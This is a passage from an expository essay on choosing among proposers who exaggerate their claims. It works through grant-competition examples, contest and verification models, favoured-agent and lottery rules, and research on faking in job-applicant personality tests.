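Both parts of the gap increase with h, so a chooser who invites more proposers should expect more honest overestimation and more exaggeration. The winner's true value also increases, because equal exaggeration leaves the ranking unchanged. Unequal exaggeration can change the winner. In the foundation example, when two charities apply, the leading one promises to teach 450 adults and teaches 340. When twenty apply, it promises 702 and teaches 432, so more adults are taught but the shortfall grows from 110 to 270.

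A funder that judged its competitions by how well winners kept their promises would therefore wrongly conclude that inviting more charities made the results worse. If it expanded a competition from five charities to twenty, the average shortfall would grow from 195 adults to 270, but the average grant would teach 50 more people.

The officer also has to discount the same claim more heavily when there are more applicants, because the exaggeration she subtracts before halving now depends on the number of rivals. A promise of 464 adults is worth about 347 from one of two applicants, 326 from one of five and 313 from one of twenty.

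The gains from extra applicants shrink quickly, however. The third charity raises the expected result by 20 adults, the sixth by about 7 and the twentieth by fewer than 2. Expected penalties also grow, from 12% of the winner's prize with two proposers to 32% with five and 48% with twenty. With twenty, each charity can expect only 2.6% of the prize on average, against 5% if everyone were honest. If writing an application costs more than that, some of the twenty will stay away, and a funder that counts their wasted work as a loss has reason to invite fewer.

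### When competition makes proposers gamble

A proposer can also raise its chance of leading without lying. A charity might propose an untested teaching method, or base its forecast on one small pilot instead of five years of records. The forecast may come out very high or very low, but a very low one does little harm to a charity that would probably have lost anyway. Checks for deliberate lies won't catch this.

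*Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) shows that this kind of gambling can make a larger contest worse at picking good contestants. In its example, half the contestants are strong and half are weak. Playing safe gives a middling result, which is better for strong contestants than for weak ones. Taking a risk gives either the best possible result or the worst. The gamble succeeds a quarter of the time for strong contestants and a fifth of the time for weak ones.

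With two contestants, a weak one plays safe because it then wins 25% of the time, compared with an expected 20% from gambling. It loses to a strong rival but has an even chance against another weak one. Everyone plays safe, so the probability that a strong contestant wins is 75%, the chance that at least one of the two is strong.

If there were three contestants and everyone still played safe, a weak contestant could win only if both rivals were also weak, and then only one time in three, for a total chance of one in twelve. Gambling raises that chance to one in five, so the weak contestants gamble while the strong ones continue to play safe. The chance that a strong contestant wins then falls to 66.5%, whereas it would have risen to 87.5% if nobody had changed strategy. (The paper gives 48.5% for three contestants, but this seems to be a mistake in counting the possible line-ups, since the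 winning chances it lists for each type imply 66.5%.) As the number of contestants grows without limit, everyone gambles and the chance that a strong contestant wins falls towards 56%, only slightly above the 50% that a random draw would give.

Hvide and Kristiansen separate a statistical effect, the change in the odds when strategies stay fixed, from an equilibrium effect, the further change as contestants adjust their strategies. The equilibrium effect can also undo the benefit of a stronger field. If strong contestants make up 60% of the pool instead of 50%, the chance that one of them wins the two-person contest falls from 75% to 74.4%, because the weak ones start to gamble. The loss is very small, but it means screening applicants for quality doesn't always improve the winner.

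The example allows only two strategies and uses one particular choice of odds. In *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, Fang and Noe (2018) let contestants choose any pattern of risk as long as their average performance matches their ability and no performance falls below zero. In small contests, the weak contestants concede to the strong and compete among themselves. Above a certain size, at least one strong rival is almost sure to be present, so conceding is no longer worthwhile and the weak start taking risks large enough to beat the strong. Adding contestants beyond that size does not improve the expected quality of the winner.

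Suppose half of the contestants are strong and a strong one performs four times as well on average as a weak one. In Fang and Noe's model, the winner is then strong 75% of the time with two contestants and 80% of the time with three or more. If nobody could take risks, the figure would be 97% with five contestants and almost 100% with twenty. The figure stays at 80% in the model because a weak contestant can always imitate a strong one a quarter of the time and score zero the rest of the time. This guarantees it at least a quarter of a strong contestant's chance of winning, however many contestants there are.

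Extra contestants can do harm in this model if they are weaker on average than those already competing. Fang and Noe give the example of a firm choosing a chief executive. The firm may do better with an internal contest than an open one, even though the best candidate might be outside. They contrast their results with earlier work by Ryvkin, where contestants cannot control the noise and a larger field always improves the winner. The tournament model above behaves like Ryvkin's because its proposers choose how much to exaggerate but cannot make their estimates noisier.

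These papers study risks in actual performance, so they apply most directly to a charity that adopts an untested method and less directly to forecasts. But Fang and Noe had false claims in mind too. An earlier version, *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2018), gives examples of how people compete for grants, including researchers who falsify data or exaggerate its significance.

### Where extra proposers stop helping

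Extra proposers also stop helping at some point when lying is the only problem. Once everyone claims the maximum, even a second proposer adds nothing. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also found that, under the best possible selection rule, the chooser gains nothing from adding proposers beyond some finite number.

As in Li's model, proposers stay honest only if the weakest has at least r times the strongest one's chance of winning. With more proposers, the weakest one's chance shrinks, and the chooser has to reduce the strongest one's chance in the same proportion. She therefore can't favour strong proposers over weak ones any more heavily with fifty proposers than with ten. Fang and Noe's ceiling has the same form, with the ratio of the contestants' abilities in place of r.

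Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's equations imply that when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest average value any rule can achieve is 1/(1 + √r). They also give a simpler limit of 1/r on the number of proposers ever needed, which holds for any distribution of values.

| Retained share (r) | Highest achievable average value | Proposers needed to reach it | Simple limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
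| 0.50 | 0.59 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 9 | 20 |

With r = 0.2, the best rule gives the chooser 0.66 with two proposers and 0.69 with three, and a fourth adds less than 0.001. The result for two proposers is almost as good as the 0.67 she would average by choosing the better of two honest proposals. Twenty honest proposers would give her 0.95, but if proposers can lie, she gets no more from twenty than from four.

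Cutting the retained share from 0.20 to 0.05, through more reliable checks or longer bans, raises the highest achievable value from 0.69 to 0.82 and the best number of proposers to invite from four to nine. A foundation that already has five applicants and can take back only part of a grant would gain more by improving its checks than by advertising for more applicants.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk note that in standard auctions an additional bidder always helps the seller, though each one helps less than the last, because a bidder has to back a high bid with money. But *Optimality Of Non-Competitive Allocation Rules* (2013), a working paper on choosing without payments, concludes that inviting more proposers can be counterproductive, and that the chooser should instead study the situation closely and design a good rule for a few proposers.

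A chooser who receives too many applications can discard some at random. In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model, one way to carry out the best rule for a large field starts by excluding some applicants by lot, and the chooser loses nothing by doing so. The two researchers compare this to stories on job-search forums about personnel departments that throw away an "unlucky" pile of applications.

This ceiling depends on a penalty that takes the same share of the prize for every lie. In the tournament model, where the penalty grows with the size of the lie and all proposers exaggerate equally, the twentieth charity still improves the result a little. So the officer needs to consider what happens to a charity caught exaggerating before she decides how widely to advertise. If every exaggerator gets the same ban, a handful of applicants is enough. If bigger lies bring bigger penalties, she can justify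 inviting more, as long as the small improvement is worth the extra applications.

She might invite everyone and then shortlist a few, to try to combine a wide search with a small contest. *When Everyone Can Submit* (2026) examines contests in which the organiser wants the single best performance and first narrows the field using a ranking of the contestants' abilities. For very large fields, the best design is a shortlist of two who compete for a single prize. In numerical tests with three distributions of ability, this design was best for every field size tried. Even when the ranking was very noisy, two shortlisted contestants outperformed the best open contest.

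That result concerns effort rather than honesty, and the organiser's ranking, though noisy, contains some information about ability. The officer has only the charities' own numbers. If she used those to pick two finalists and then checked the winner, every applicant would have the same reason to exaggerate as before, now to reach the shortlist. A shortlist would protect her from the effects of a large field only if she based it on something the applicants couldn't easily inflate, such as their results under earlier grants.

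## Predicting whether the most inflated claim wins

The most inflated claim is the one with the largest exaggeration, which isn't always the highest claim. A charity that expects to teach 100 adults and promises 350 exaggerates by 250, but it loses to a charity that expects to teach 400 and promises 450, an exaggeration of only 50. How often the most inflated claim wins depends on how much exaggeration varies among proposers and on whether the chooser checks before making the award.

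### When exaggeration gives nobody an edge

If every charity adds the same number of adults to its estimate, the charity with the highest honest estimate still wins, as in the earlier examples. It also wins if every charity adds 50%. In that case the most inflated claim, measured in adults added, always wins, because 50% of the highest estimate is the largest addition. The officer still chooses as well as she would from honest claims.

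If every proposer claims the maximum, the chooser has to pick at random. In the contest with five proposers and values between 0 and 1, a proposer with a proposal worth 0.1 then exaggerates by 0.9, and one with a proposal worth 0.8 by only 0.2. The worst proposal has the most inflated claim, but it has the same one-in-five chance of winning as every other proposal.

### When proposers exaggerate by different amounts

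Now suppose some proposers exaggerate more than others and claims have no ceiling. In an illustrative extension of the running example, each claim is the sum of a true value, an honest error and an exaggeration. The three are independent and normal, each with standard deviation 1. The average exaggeration doesn't matter here, because it raises every claim equally.

With two proposers, the chance that the more inflated claim wins follows in four steps.

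1. The three variances add up to 3, so claims have a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73.
2. The correlation between exaggeration and claim (ρ) is 1/1.73 = 0.58.
3. The difference between the two exaggerations and the difference between the two claims have the same correlation, 0.58. The more inflated claim wins when these differences have the same sign.
4. For two normal quantities with mean zero and correlation ρ, the chance of having the same sign is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 70% here.

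If exaggeration has only half the spread of the other two parts, ρ falls to one third and the chance to 61%.

In a larger field, the most inflated claim loses more often than it wins. Numerical integration gives it about a 45% chance of winning with five proposers and 34% with ten, which is still more than three times the 10% chance from a random draw. All three parts of the claim have the same spread, so with ten proposers the truly best proposal also has about a 34% chance, as does the one whose honest error raises its claim the most.

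The average winner can be described with the formulas used earlier for honest claims. Let s be the standard deviation of exaggeration and m again the expected highest of n standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for ten proposers. Then:

- winner's average exaggeration above the mean = m s² / √(τ² + σ² + s²)
- winner's average true value above the mean = m τ² / √(τ² + σ² + s²)

With ten proposers and equal spreads, both come to 0.89. The winner has exaggerated more than most, but its proposal is also better than most. In the foundation example, the winner would teach 389 adults on average, compared with 300 for the average applicant and 409 for the winner if all ten had exaggerated equally. Because exaggeration and true value are independent here, the proposer that exaggerates most is only average in true value.

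| Spread of exaggeration (s) | More inflated of two wins | Winner's exaggeration above the mean, ten proposers | Winner's true value above the mean, ten proposers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.51 | 0.63 |

These results are fairly reassuring because they assume a bell curve, which rules out a few proposers exaggerating enormously while the rest barely do so. If nine proposers are honest and the tenth adds 3, the tenth wins about 70% of the time. Research on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people select by it, covers the extreme case. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper about training AI systems, considers scores that combine a true value with an independent error. It proves that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, the average true value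 of options scoring above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. Picking the highest claim from a vast field of such proposers would then be no better than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the gap between measure and true value is normally distributed, but shows that measure and true value can become negatively correlated when the gap follows a power law.

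### Job applicants who fake personality tests

Personality tests for job applicants are a close parallel, because applicants describe themselves and the employer may rank them by their answers. *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* (Rosse, Stecher and colleagues, 1998) tested 197 applicants for jobs such as housekeeper or desk clerk with a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort, as well as 73 current employees, who knew that their managers wouldn't see the results. The test included questions designed to detect deliberate faking, and 13% of the applicants with complete data scored at least three standard deviations above the average employee on them.

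When the researchers ranked applicants by how conscientious they claimed to be, these extreme fakers took seven of the top eight places, nine of the top 16 and 19 of the top 81. Their share grew as selection became stricter. The questions detect faking through answers that look too good to be true, so a few unusually virtuous applicants may have counted as fakers.

Peterson, Griffith and Converse (2009), in *Examining the Role of Applicant Faking in Hiring Decisions*, measured faking more directly. In their experiment, 370 students took a conscientiousness test twice, once believing they were applying for a customer service job and once with no job at stake. Of these students, 19.5% scored so much higher as applicants that measurement error was an unlikely explanation. These fakers were a minority (40.5%) of the top tenth of applicants, but none of those who reached it would have done so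 with their honest scores.

The amount of faking correlated at 0.56 with the applicant's score, close to the 0.58 in the worked example. If the scores were normally distributed, the one who faked more of two randomly chosen applicants would score higher 69% of the time.

### Why some proposers exaggerate more than others

One reason is that some people have more scruples than others. Reuben, Rey-Biel and colleagues (2011), in *The Emergence of Male Leadership in Competitive Environments*, asked groups of business students to choose a representative for a contest in adding numbers. The students had done the same task 15 months earlier, and the researchers paid them to recall their scores accurately. Each student then told the group what score to expect from them, and was free to lie. About half claimed exactly the score they remembered, 31% claimed more and 18% claimed less. The average overstatement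 was 0.1 additions when representatives received no extra fee and 0.9 when they received $75.

In this experiment, honest error was larger than deliberate exaggeration. On average, men remembered 2.3 more correct additions than they had achieved, and women 0.9 more. The chosen representatives remembered 3.7 too many. Groups mostly picked whoever made the highest claim, so they tended to pick people with inflated claims. A check for deliberate lies would have missed most of the inflation.

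Proposers also differ in what they would lose if the chooser caught them exaggerating. Suppose the prize is 100 and the check probability is 0.64. A charity that would lose 25 from a ban has a retained share of 0.2, as before. One that depends on the foundation and would lose 100 has a negative retained share, so it can never gain by exaggerating. One that plans to close after this project would lose nothing from a ban, so its retained share is 0.36 and it has the most reason of the three to exaggerate.

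Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk (2012), in *Limited liability and mechanism design in procurement*, find a similar pattern among contractors who bid before they know what the work will cost. A firm with few assets can go bankrupt if costs turn out high, so it risks less by promising a low price. When the buyer can't fully observe the firms' finances, weaker firms are more likely to win under any rule that gives firms no reason to misreport their finances. Ganuza, Gómez and Hanazono (2023), in *Pay for Performance in Procurement*, show that rewarding performance more strongly can lead to worse choices of contractor.

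Reputation works like a penalty, because an exaggerator who is caught may lose the trust of other funders too. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that the youngest applicants used nearly 50% more promotional words in their grant proposals than the oldest. This might be partly because newcomers have less reputation to lose. But promotional words, such as "revolutionary", aren't necessarily false, and the age groups may differ in other ways.

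Some claims are also harder to check than others. Rosse and colleagues cite research on job application forms that found more dishonest answers to questions employers could not verify. Suppose one charity's former pupils have moved away, and the officer has only a 30% chance of exposing an exaggeration. With the usual penalty of 25, that charity's retained share is 0.63, three times that of a charity whose exaggeration she has a 64% chance of exposing.

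Higher stakes make these differences matter more. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), people differ both in quality and in how easily they can game the measure of it. As the reward for a high score rises, scores become better evidence of people's ability to game the measure and worse evidence of their quality. A funder that doubles its grant may therefore attract better applicants but find their claims harder to interpret.

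### When weak proposers exaggerate more

In the normal example, exaggeration is independent of true value. But as the proposer's calculation showed, weak proposers have less to lose by lying, which gives them more reason to exaggerate. A ceiling on claims has the same effect because weak proposers have more room below it.

In the next table, all three spreads are still 1, but exaggeration and true value can be correlated. A negative correlation means weaker proposers exaggerate more.

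| Correlation between exaggeration and true value | More inflated of two wins | Winner's true value above the mean, ten proposers |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 62% | 0.54 |
| 0 | 70% | 0.89 |
| +0.5 | 77% | 1.15 |

When weak proposers exaggerate more, the more inflated claim wins less often, because it tends to come from the weaker proposer. The chooser still does worse, because exaggeration hides the differences in true value that she is trying to find, so honest error has more influence on which claim wins. How often inflated claims win is therefore a poor measure of the harm to the chooser.

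If exaggeration rises by exactly as much as true value falls, claims carry no information about value and the winner is average. The winner is worse than average only if exaggeration rises by more than true value falls. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, has claimed that the worst projects get built. In the model, his claim would require this larger rise in exaggeration.

The five-proposer contest with values between 0 and 1 meets this condition halfway through the unravelling, when proposers with values below 0.67 claim 1 and the stronger ones are still honest. An exaggerator then wins over 99% of the time, because at least one of the five almost always claims 1. The chosen proposal is worth 0.34 on average. The worst of the five proposals, which also has the most inflated claim, wins 34% of the time, while the best wins 3%. Once the stronger proposers also claim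 1, the average rises to 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a version without a ceiling, in which options with low true value tend to have larger gaps between score and value. A very high score is then much more likely to come from a large gap than from a high true value, so options with very high scores tend to have little true value.

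Evidence from hiring offers some support for the idea that weak candidates exaggerate more. In the experiment by Peterson and colleagues, faking correlated at −0.52 with the honest score. Part of this correlation is a statistical artefact, because the researchers calculated faking by subtracting the honest score, so an honest score that happened to be too low also made faking look larger. *The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures* avoids this problem by looking at later performance. It compares the answers 162 people gave when they applied for pharmaceutical sales jobs with their answers after they were hired. About half had faked on at least one trait, and they later performed worse than the rest.

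Speer, Delacruz and colleagues combined 80 pairs of samples in which people answered personality tests either honestly or with a reason to fake. The answers of people with a reason to fake kept 64–72% of the honest answers' ability to predict outcomes such as job performance. In the normal example, the figure is 82% if exaggeration is independent of true value and 50% if the two have a correlation of −0.5. A correlation of −0.25 gives 67%, which is within the observed range, but independent exaggeration with a wider spread could also give 67%. *Faking and the Validity of Conscientiousness* simulates 4,500 combinations of conditions. The relationship between faking and job performance is one of the three factors that most affect how well test scores predict performance, along with the share of people who fake and how much they fake.

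Strong proposers may exaggerate more if exaggerating costs them money whether they win or lose. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study contestants who pay more the more they inflate their signals, such as firms that set up shell companies to look bigger. In a large winner-takes-all contest, those near the top, who have a real chance of winning, face the most pressure to inflate. If that produced the positive correlation in the last row of the table, the chooser would do slightly better than with honest claims, where the winner is 1.09 above the mean, though the proposers would waste money on inflating.

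Grant applications may partly resemble this second pattern. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, found that Novo Nordisk Foundation applications with more promotional words were more likely to win funding and also scored higher on innovativeness, measured by how unusually they combined earlier research. The finding is about wording, not false claims, but it is a reason not to assume that the most heavily promoted proposal is the weakest.

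### When a check comes before the award

In all these cases, the proposal with the highest claim wins. This holds even if the chooser checks only after the award and then takes back part of the prize. If she checks before the award, the proposal with the most inflated claim can lose even when that claim is the highest.

Suppose one charity claims the maximum while its four rivals are honest, and the officer has a 64% chance of catching an exaggerating leader. The exaggerator is certain to lead but wins only 36% of the time. The rest of the time, the grant goes to the highest honest claim. If large exaggerations are easier to spot than small ones, the most inflated claims win even less often.

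A weaker screen removes fewer exaggerators. When Rosse and colleagues subtracted each applicant's faking score from their conscientiousness score and reranked the applicants, the number of extreme fakers in the top eight fell from seven to four.

If all five charities claim the maximum and the officer renews the evening school's grant whenever she catches the leader, the school gets the money 64% of the time and each charity wins 7% of the time, however much it exaggerated. If she instead gives the grant unchecked to one of the other four at random, each charity's chance is 20%, the same as without any check.

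## Choosing a selection rule that removes the gain from exaggeration

When the highest claim wins and exaggerators keep part of the prize, everyone has a reason to claim the maximum. A chooser who can't make her checks more reliable can still change the rule for choosing a winner. If her checks expose every lie before the award, she can name a default winner and check only when a rival makes a strong enough claim. If exaggerators keep part of the prize whatever she does, she has to give weak proposers a better chance of winning honestly by leaving part of the choice to a lottery.

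### A default and a threshold

Suppose a check costs c, measured in the same units as the value of a proposal, and always exposes a lie before the award. A liar gets nothing but pays no further penalty. Always checking the highest claim would keep everyone honest, but the chooser would pay for a check even when the best claim is poor. She does best with the rule by Ben-Porath and colleagues mentioned earlier, known as a favoured-agent rule:

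1. Before anyone makes a claim, the chooser names one proposer as the default and announces a threshold.
2. She subtracts the cost of a check from each claim. If no rival of the default is still above the threshold, the default wins and she checks nobody.
3. If at least one rival is above it, she checks whichever proposer has the highest claim after costs, which may be the default. That proposer wins if its claim is true.

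Nobody gains by lying under this rule. A rival whose true value is below the threshold can't win even by lying, because it would have to take the lead and the chooser always checks the leader. A rival above the threshold already wins whenever it is the best, and if it exaggerates to take the lead, it fails the check. As noted earlier, lying doesn't help the default either.

A proposer therefore doesn't have to guess what its rivals will claim. In *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) prove that for any rule that keeps proposers honest given what they expect of their rivals, there is another with the same expected spending on checks and the same chances of winning that keeps them honest even if they know every rival's value. The result can fail when checks are imperfect.

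### Setting the threshold

Suppose proposers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a check costs c = 0.08, and the best rival truthfully claims x. If the chooser gives the prize to the default proposer without checking, she expects 0.5. If she compares the default's claim with the rival's and checks the higher one, she gets the larger value, which averages (1 + x²)/2, minus c. The two options are equally good when x = √(2c) = 0.4. A rival therefore has to claim more than 0.4, or 0.32 after subtracting c, to trigger a check.

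The next table gives the results for this example. The last two columns show the average value of the winner minus the cost of checks.

| Proposers | Default wins unchecked | Default's total chance | Each rival's chance | Result if she always checks the leader | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 58% | 42% | 0.587 | 0.608 |
| 5 | 2.6% | 20.8% | 19.8% | 0.753 | 0.754 |

The rule saves the chooser many checks when there are two proposers, but when there are five, some rival nearly always passes the threshold, so the rule hardly differs from checking every leader. An officer with five applicants and a reliable check could skip the default and lose almost nothing.

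The default can also be an option whose value the chooser already knows, such as the evening school. A charity must then beat the school by more than the cost of a check. In this example, the school should be the default if it is worth more than 0.32, even though the average charity is worth 0.5, because the officer then funds a charity only after checking it, and the good ones still win. With a charity as the default, she sometimes funds a poor one unchecked. With two charities and a school worth 0.35, making the school the default raises the result from 0.608 to 0.613.

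If the default has to be one of the proposers, Ben-Porath and colleagues find that the chooser should favour one that is expensive to check, has good prospects or whose value she is already fairly sure of. Favouring proposers that are expensive to check gives every charity a reason to keep disorganised records, because they make it more likely to become the default. The chooser should also ignore any part of a claim that no check could test, since a proposer could write whatever helped it most.

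A foundation that makes one grant a year may not know how values are distributed. It needs to know less than it might seem, because the odds of values above the threshold don't affect where the threshold should be. Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider a chooser who prepares for the worst distribution consistent with what she knows. A favoured-agent rule is still among the best, but its threshold no longer depends on the cost of a check:

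- If she knows only that all values lie between 0 and 1, she sets the threshold at 0 and checks the leader whenever a rival claims more than the cost of a check.
- If she also knows that each proposer's average value is at least 0.45 and that values are independent, she sets it at 0.45, so a rival has to claim more than 0.53.
- If she knows the averages but can't assume independence, she sets it at 1. No rival can pass, and the default always wins. A strong claim from a rival might come exactly when the default is worth even more, and she would then have paid for a check she didn't need.

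*Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (2026) extends the approach to cases where proposals arrive one at a time and proposers wait in a queue. The chooser considers only the highest claim in the queue and checks it when she makes the award. A cutoff is still her best rule.

### If the check is not certain

The favoured-agent rule depends on the chooser checking as she promised. Suppose there are five proposers and her check misses one lie in ten. A rival worth 0.3 has no chance of winning honestly, but it wins 10% of the time if it claims 1 while the others are honest. Every rival below the threshold gains by claiming more than the threshold. So do some rivals above it, such as one worth 0.5, which wins only 6% of the time when honest. Once these proposers claim the maximum, the unravelling described earlier can begin.

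In an extension of the model, Ben-Porath and colleagues let the chooser fine liars as well as deny them the prize, and find that she then needs to check the leader only with the critical probability, V / (V + L). With a prize V of 100 and a penalty L of 25, she can leave one leader in five unchecked, provided the proposers can't tell in advance which one. Her average spending per leader falls from 0.08 to 0.064, and the best threshold for claims falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

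They also show that very small flaws in the check do little harm if the chooser adjusts the rule slightly. If the check reveals nothing, she should give the prize to the proposer with the best prospects. They do not resolve the cases in between.

### More prizes than checks

Even free and flawless checks may not deter exaggeration if the chooser has more prizes than checks. Suppose the foundation has two grants and the officer can check one charity. If she funded the two charities with the highest claims and checked one of them at random, a weak charity could claim the maximum and go unchecked half the time.

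A simple remedy is to check the highest claim, fund that charity if it told the truth, and draw lots among the other four for the second grant. A weak charity that lies to make the highest claim gets nothing, whereas an honest one has a one-in-four chance in the draw. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two winners are worth 1.25 together on average, compared with 1.50 for the best two and 1.00 for two chosen at random.

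Honest charities do strictly better than liars here, so the officer can award more on merit before lying becomes worthwhile. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, work out how much she can award this way. In their model, the chooser has m prizes and k checks, with k smaller than m, and uses two cutoffs. A proposer wins on merit if its claim is above the higher cutoff and among the m highest, or above the lower cutoff and among the k highest. The chooser checks up to k of these winners, chosen at random, and gives out the remaining prizes by lottery. They suggest the model could apply to work permits for skilled immigrants, such as those Canada awards on applicants' skills and experience.

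Under this rule, whether a proposer is honest depends on how strong it expects its rivals to be. If a weak proposer learned that it had many strong rivals, it would know that no prizes would be left for the lottery, and it would do better to lie. The officer should therefore keep the claims secret until the deadline.

### When liars keep part of the prize

If liars keep a share r of the prize on average, then, as explained earlier, the weakest proposer must have at least r times the strongest proposer's chance of winning. With r = 0.2, the strongest can be at most five times as likely to win as the weakest. The chooser has to raise the chances of weak proposers, limit those of strong ones, or both. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk find that the best way to do this depends on the number of proposers.

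With few proposers, the chooser sets a minimum and a maximum claim, picks the highest claim within those limits and breaks ties at random. A proposer whose value is below the minimum may claim the minimum without penalty. The limits below are for r = 0.2 and values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Proposers | Lowest claim allowed | Highest claim allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
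| 4 or more | a single bar at 0.69 | a single bar at 0.69 |

With two proposers, one worth less than 0.37 claims 0.37. It ties if its rival is also worth less than 0.37, so it wins 18% of the time. If it claims 0.84 instead, it wins 92% of the time but keeps only a fifth of the prize on average when it wins, so its expected share is still 18%. The lower limit gives weak proposers a chance to win ties, and the upper limit makes those who exaggerate tie with every strong rival.

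The two limits move closer together as the number of proposers grows. With four or more proposers, the limits are equal, and the chooser asks only whether each proposal is above or below a threshold. She shortlists every proposer that claims to be above it, adds each of the others with a fixed probability, and picks the winner at random from the shortlist. If the shortlist is empty, she picks at random from all the proposers.

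With five charities and r = 0.2, the bar is at 0.69, and a charity below it has a 16% chance of making the shortlist. If all charities report honestly, one above the bar wins 45% of the time and one below it wins 9% of the time. A weak charity that claims to be above the bar would also win 45% of the time, but it would keep only a fifth of the prize. Its expected payoff is therefore 9% of the prize, the same as from an honest claim. The chosen proposal is worth 0.69 on average, compared with 0.50 for a random pick.

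The best bar is equal to the average value of the winner. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk explain this by comparing chances of winning to lottery tickets. If the chooser moves a proposal from just below the bar to just above it, that proposal gets more tickets and all the others become less likely to win. This helps her only if the proposal is worth more than the average winner. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their equation for the bar z becomes

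r z² = (1 − z)², so z = 1 / (1 + √r)

This is the highest achievable average value given earlier, 0.59 for r = 0.5. It rises to 0.76 if liars lose nine-tenths of the prize (r = 0.1).

The shortlist reaches this result only if there are enough proposers that at least one is above the bar fairly often. In this example, the researchers' condition simplifies to zⁿ ≤ 1 − z. With r = 0.5, two proposers are enough, because z² is 0.34 and 1 − z is 0.41. With r = 0.1, six are needed, because five just miss the condition (z⁵ is 0.253 and 1 − z is 0.240). With five, the chooser would use claim limits, but they would be only about 0.02 apart.

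### A raffle that is harder to upset

Honesty is not the only equilibrium under either of these rules. Suppose every weak charity in the five-charity example claims to be above the bar. All five then make the shortlist, and each weak one can expect a fifth of a one-in-five chance, or 4% of the prize. If one of them became honest again, it would make the shortlist 16% of the time and win a fifth of those draws, or about 3% of the prize. So they all keep lying, and the chooser is back to picking at random. The rule with claim limits has the same weakness, because a charity can't win with a lower claim if all the others claim the maximum allowed.

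The chooser can avoid this by holding a raffle, with five tickets for each charity that claims to be above the bar and one for each of the others. A weak charity that lies gets five times as many tickets, but its chance of winning rises less than fivefold because the extra tickets also enlarge the pool. If it wins, it keeps only a fifth of the prize on average, so it does better by being honest, whatever the others do.

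With five charities, this raffle works best with a bar at about 0.6. The winner is then worth 0.65 on average instead of 0.69, but the chooser also gets a margin for error. If liars actually keep 25% of the prize instead of 20%, weak charities gain by lying under the shortlist rule even when everyone else is honest, whereas honesty remains an equilibrium in the raffle until liars keep about 29%.

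### When checks cost money and penalties are limited

Li combines costly checks with limited penalties and lets the chooser decide how often to check each winner. Suppose a check costs 0.08 and a caught liar keeps a fifth of the prize. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equations give a different rule for each size of field:

- With two proposers, the chooser awards the prize by lot and without a check if both claims are below 0.45. Otherwise the highest claim wins. She checks a winner that claimed 0.5 with probability 0.69 and one that claimed 1 with probability 0.97.
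- With three proposers, she treats all claims below 0.69 alike and all claims above 0.77 alike.
- With four or more, she uses a shortlist with a bar at 0.74 and checks the winner only if it claimed to be above the bar.

The chooser checks higher claims more often because they are more likely to win and so more tempting to fake. With four or more proposers, the chooser gets an average value of 0.64 from the winner after paying for the checks.

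If checks were free, the person choosing would need an upper limit on claims even with two proposers. When checks cost money, she saves by giving more of the weak proposers an equal chance without a check. Those proposers then have less reason to lie, so she can let the strongest proposer win outright. For the same reason, a larger penalty doesn't always help her distinguish among the strongest. In Li's example with eight proposers and a check that costs 0.4, the group of top proposers she treats alike first grows and then shrinks as the penalty rises.

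The number of proposers can also change whom she should favour. If one group tends to have better proposals than another, she should favour that group when few proposers compete and may ignore the weaker group when many do. If two groups are equally good on average but one is more variable, she should favour the more predictable group when few compete and the more variable group when many do, because the more variable group is more likely to include outstanding proposals.

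### When proposers waste effort on exaggeration

Lotteries can also help when the chooser can't check claims at all but exaggeration takes effort. In Li and Qiu's model, the chooser wants to pick good proposers but also counts the effort they waste on inflating their claims as a loss. For any given range of values, she does best either to let the highest claim win and accept the waste, or to narrow the differences in proposers' chances of winning until exaggerating is no longer worth the effort. Only partly reducing the waste is never the best choice.

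With a single prize and many proposers, the best rule is almost an ordinary contest in which the highest claim wins, except that the chooser partly randomizes the chances of a small group near the top. This change is worth making however large the field becomes, because the strongest proposers waste the most effort on outdoing each other and are so similar in value that choosing the wrong one loses little value. When there are many prizes, the chooser should instead randomize around the cutoff for winning one, where a small exaggeration would otherwise make the most difference.

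This argument for randomizing applies only if the chooser cares about the proposers' effort. A foundation that cared only about how many adults learned to read would not benefit from randomizing in this way, though it might still need a lottery for the reasons given earlier.

### Keeping to the rule

Apart from the literal raffle, all these rules come from models that assume the chooser can commit to a rule in advance. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) lists three things a chooser in a similar model must commit to: paying for checks that never find a liar, following a decision rule that isn't always the best one given what she has learned, and penalizing anyone she catches.

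The checks may be the hardest of these to defend to the trustees, because if the favoured-agent rule works, an officer could spend a week on a check every year and never catch anyone. But if she stopped and the charities found out, the weak ones would have nothing to lose by exaggerating the following year.

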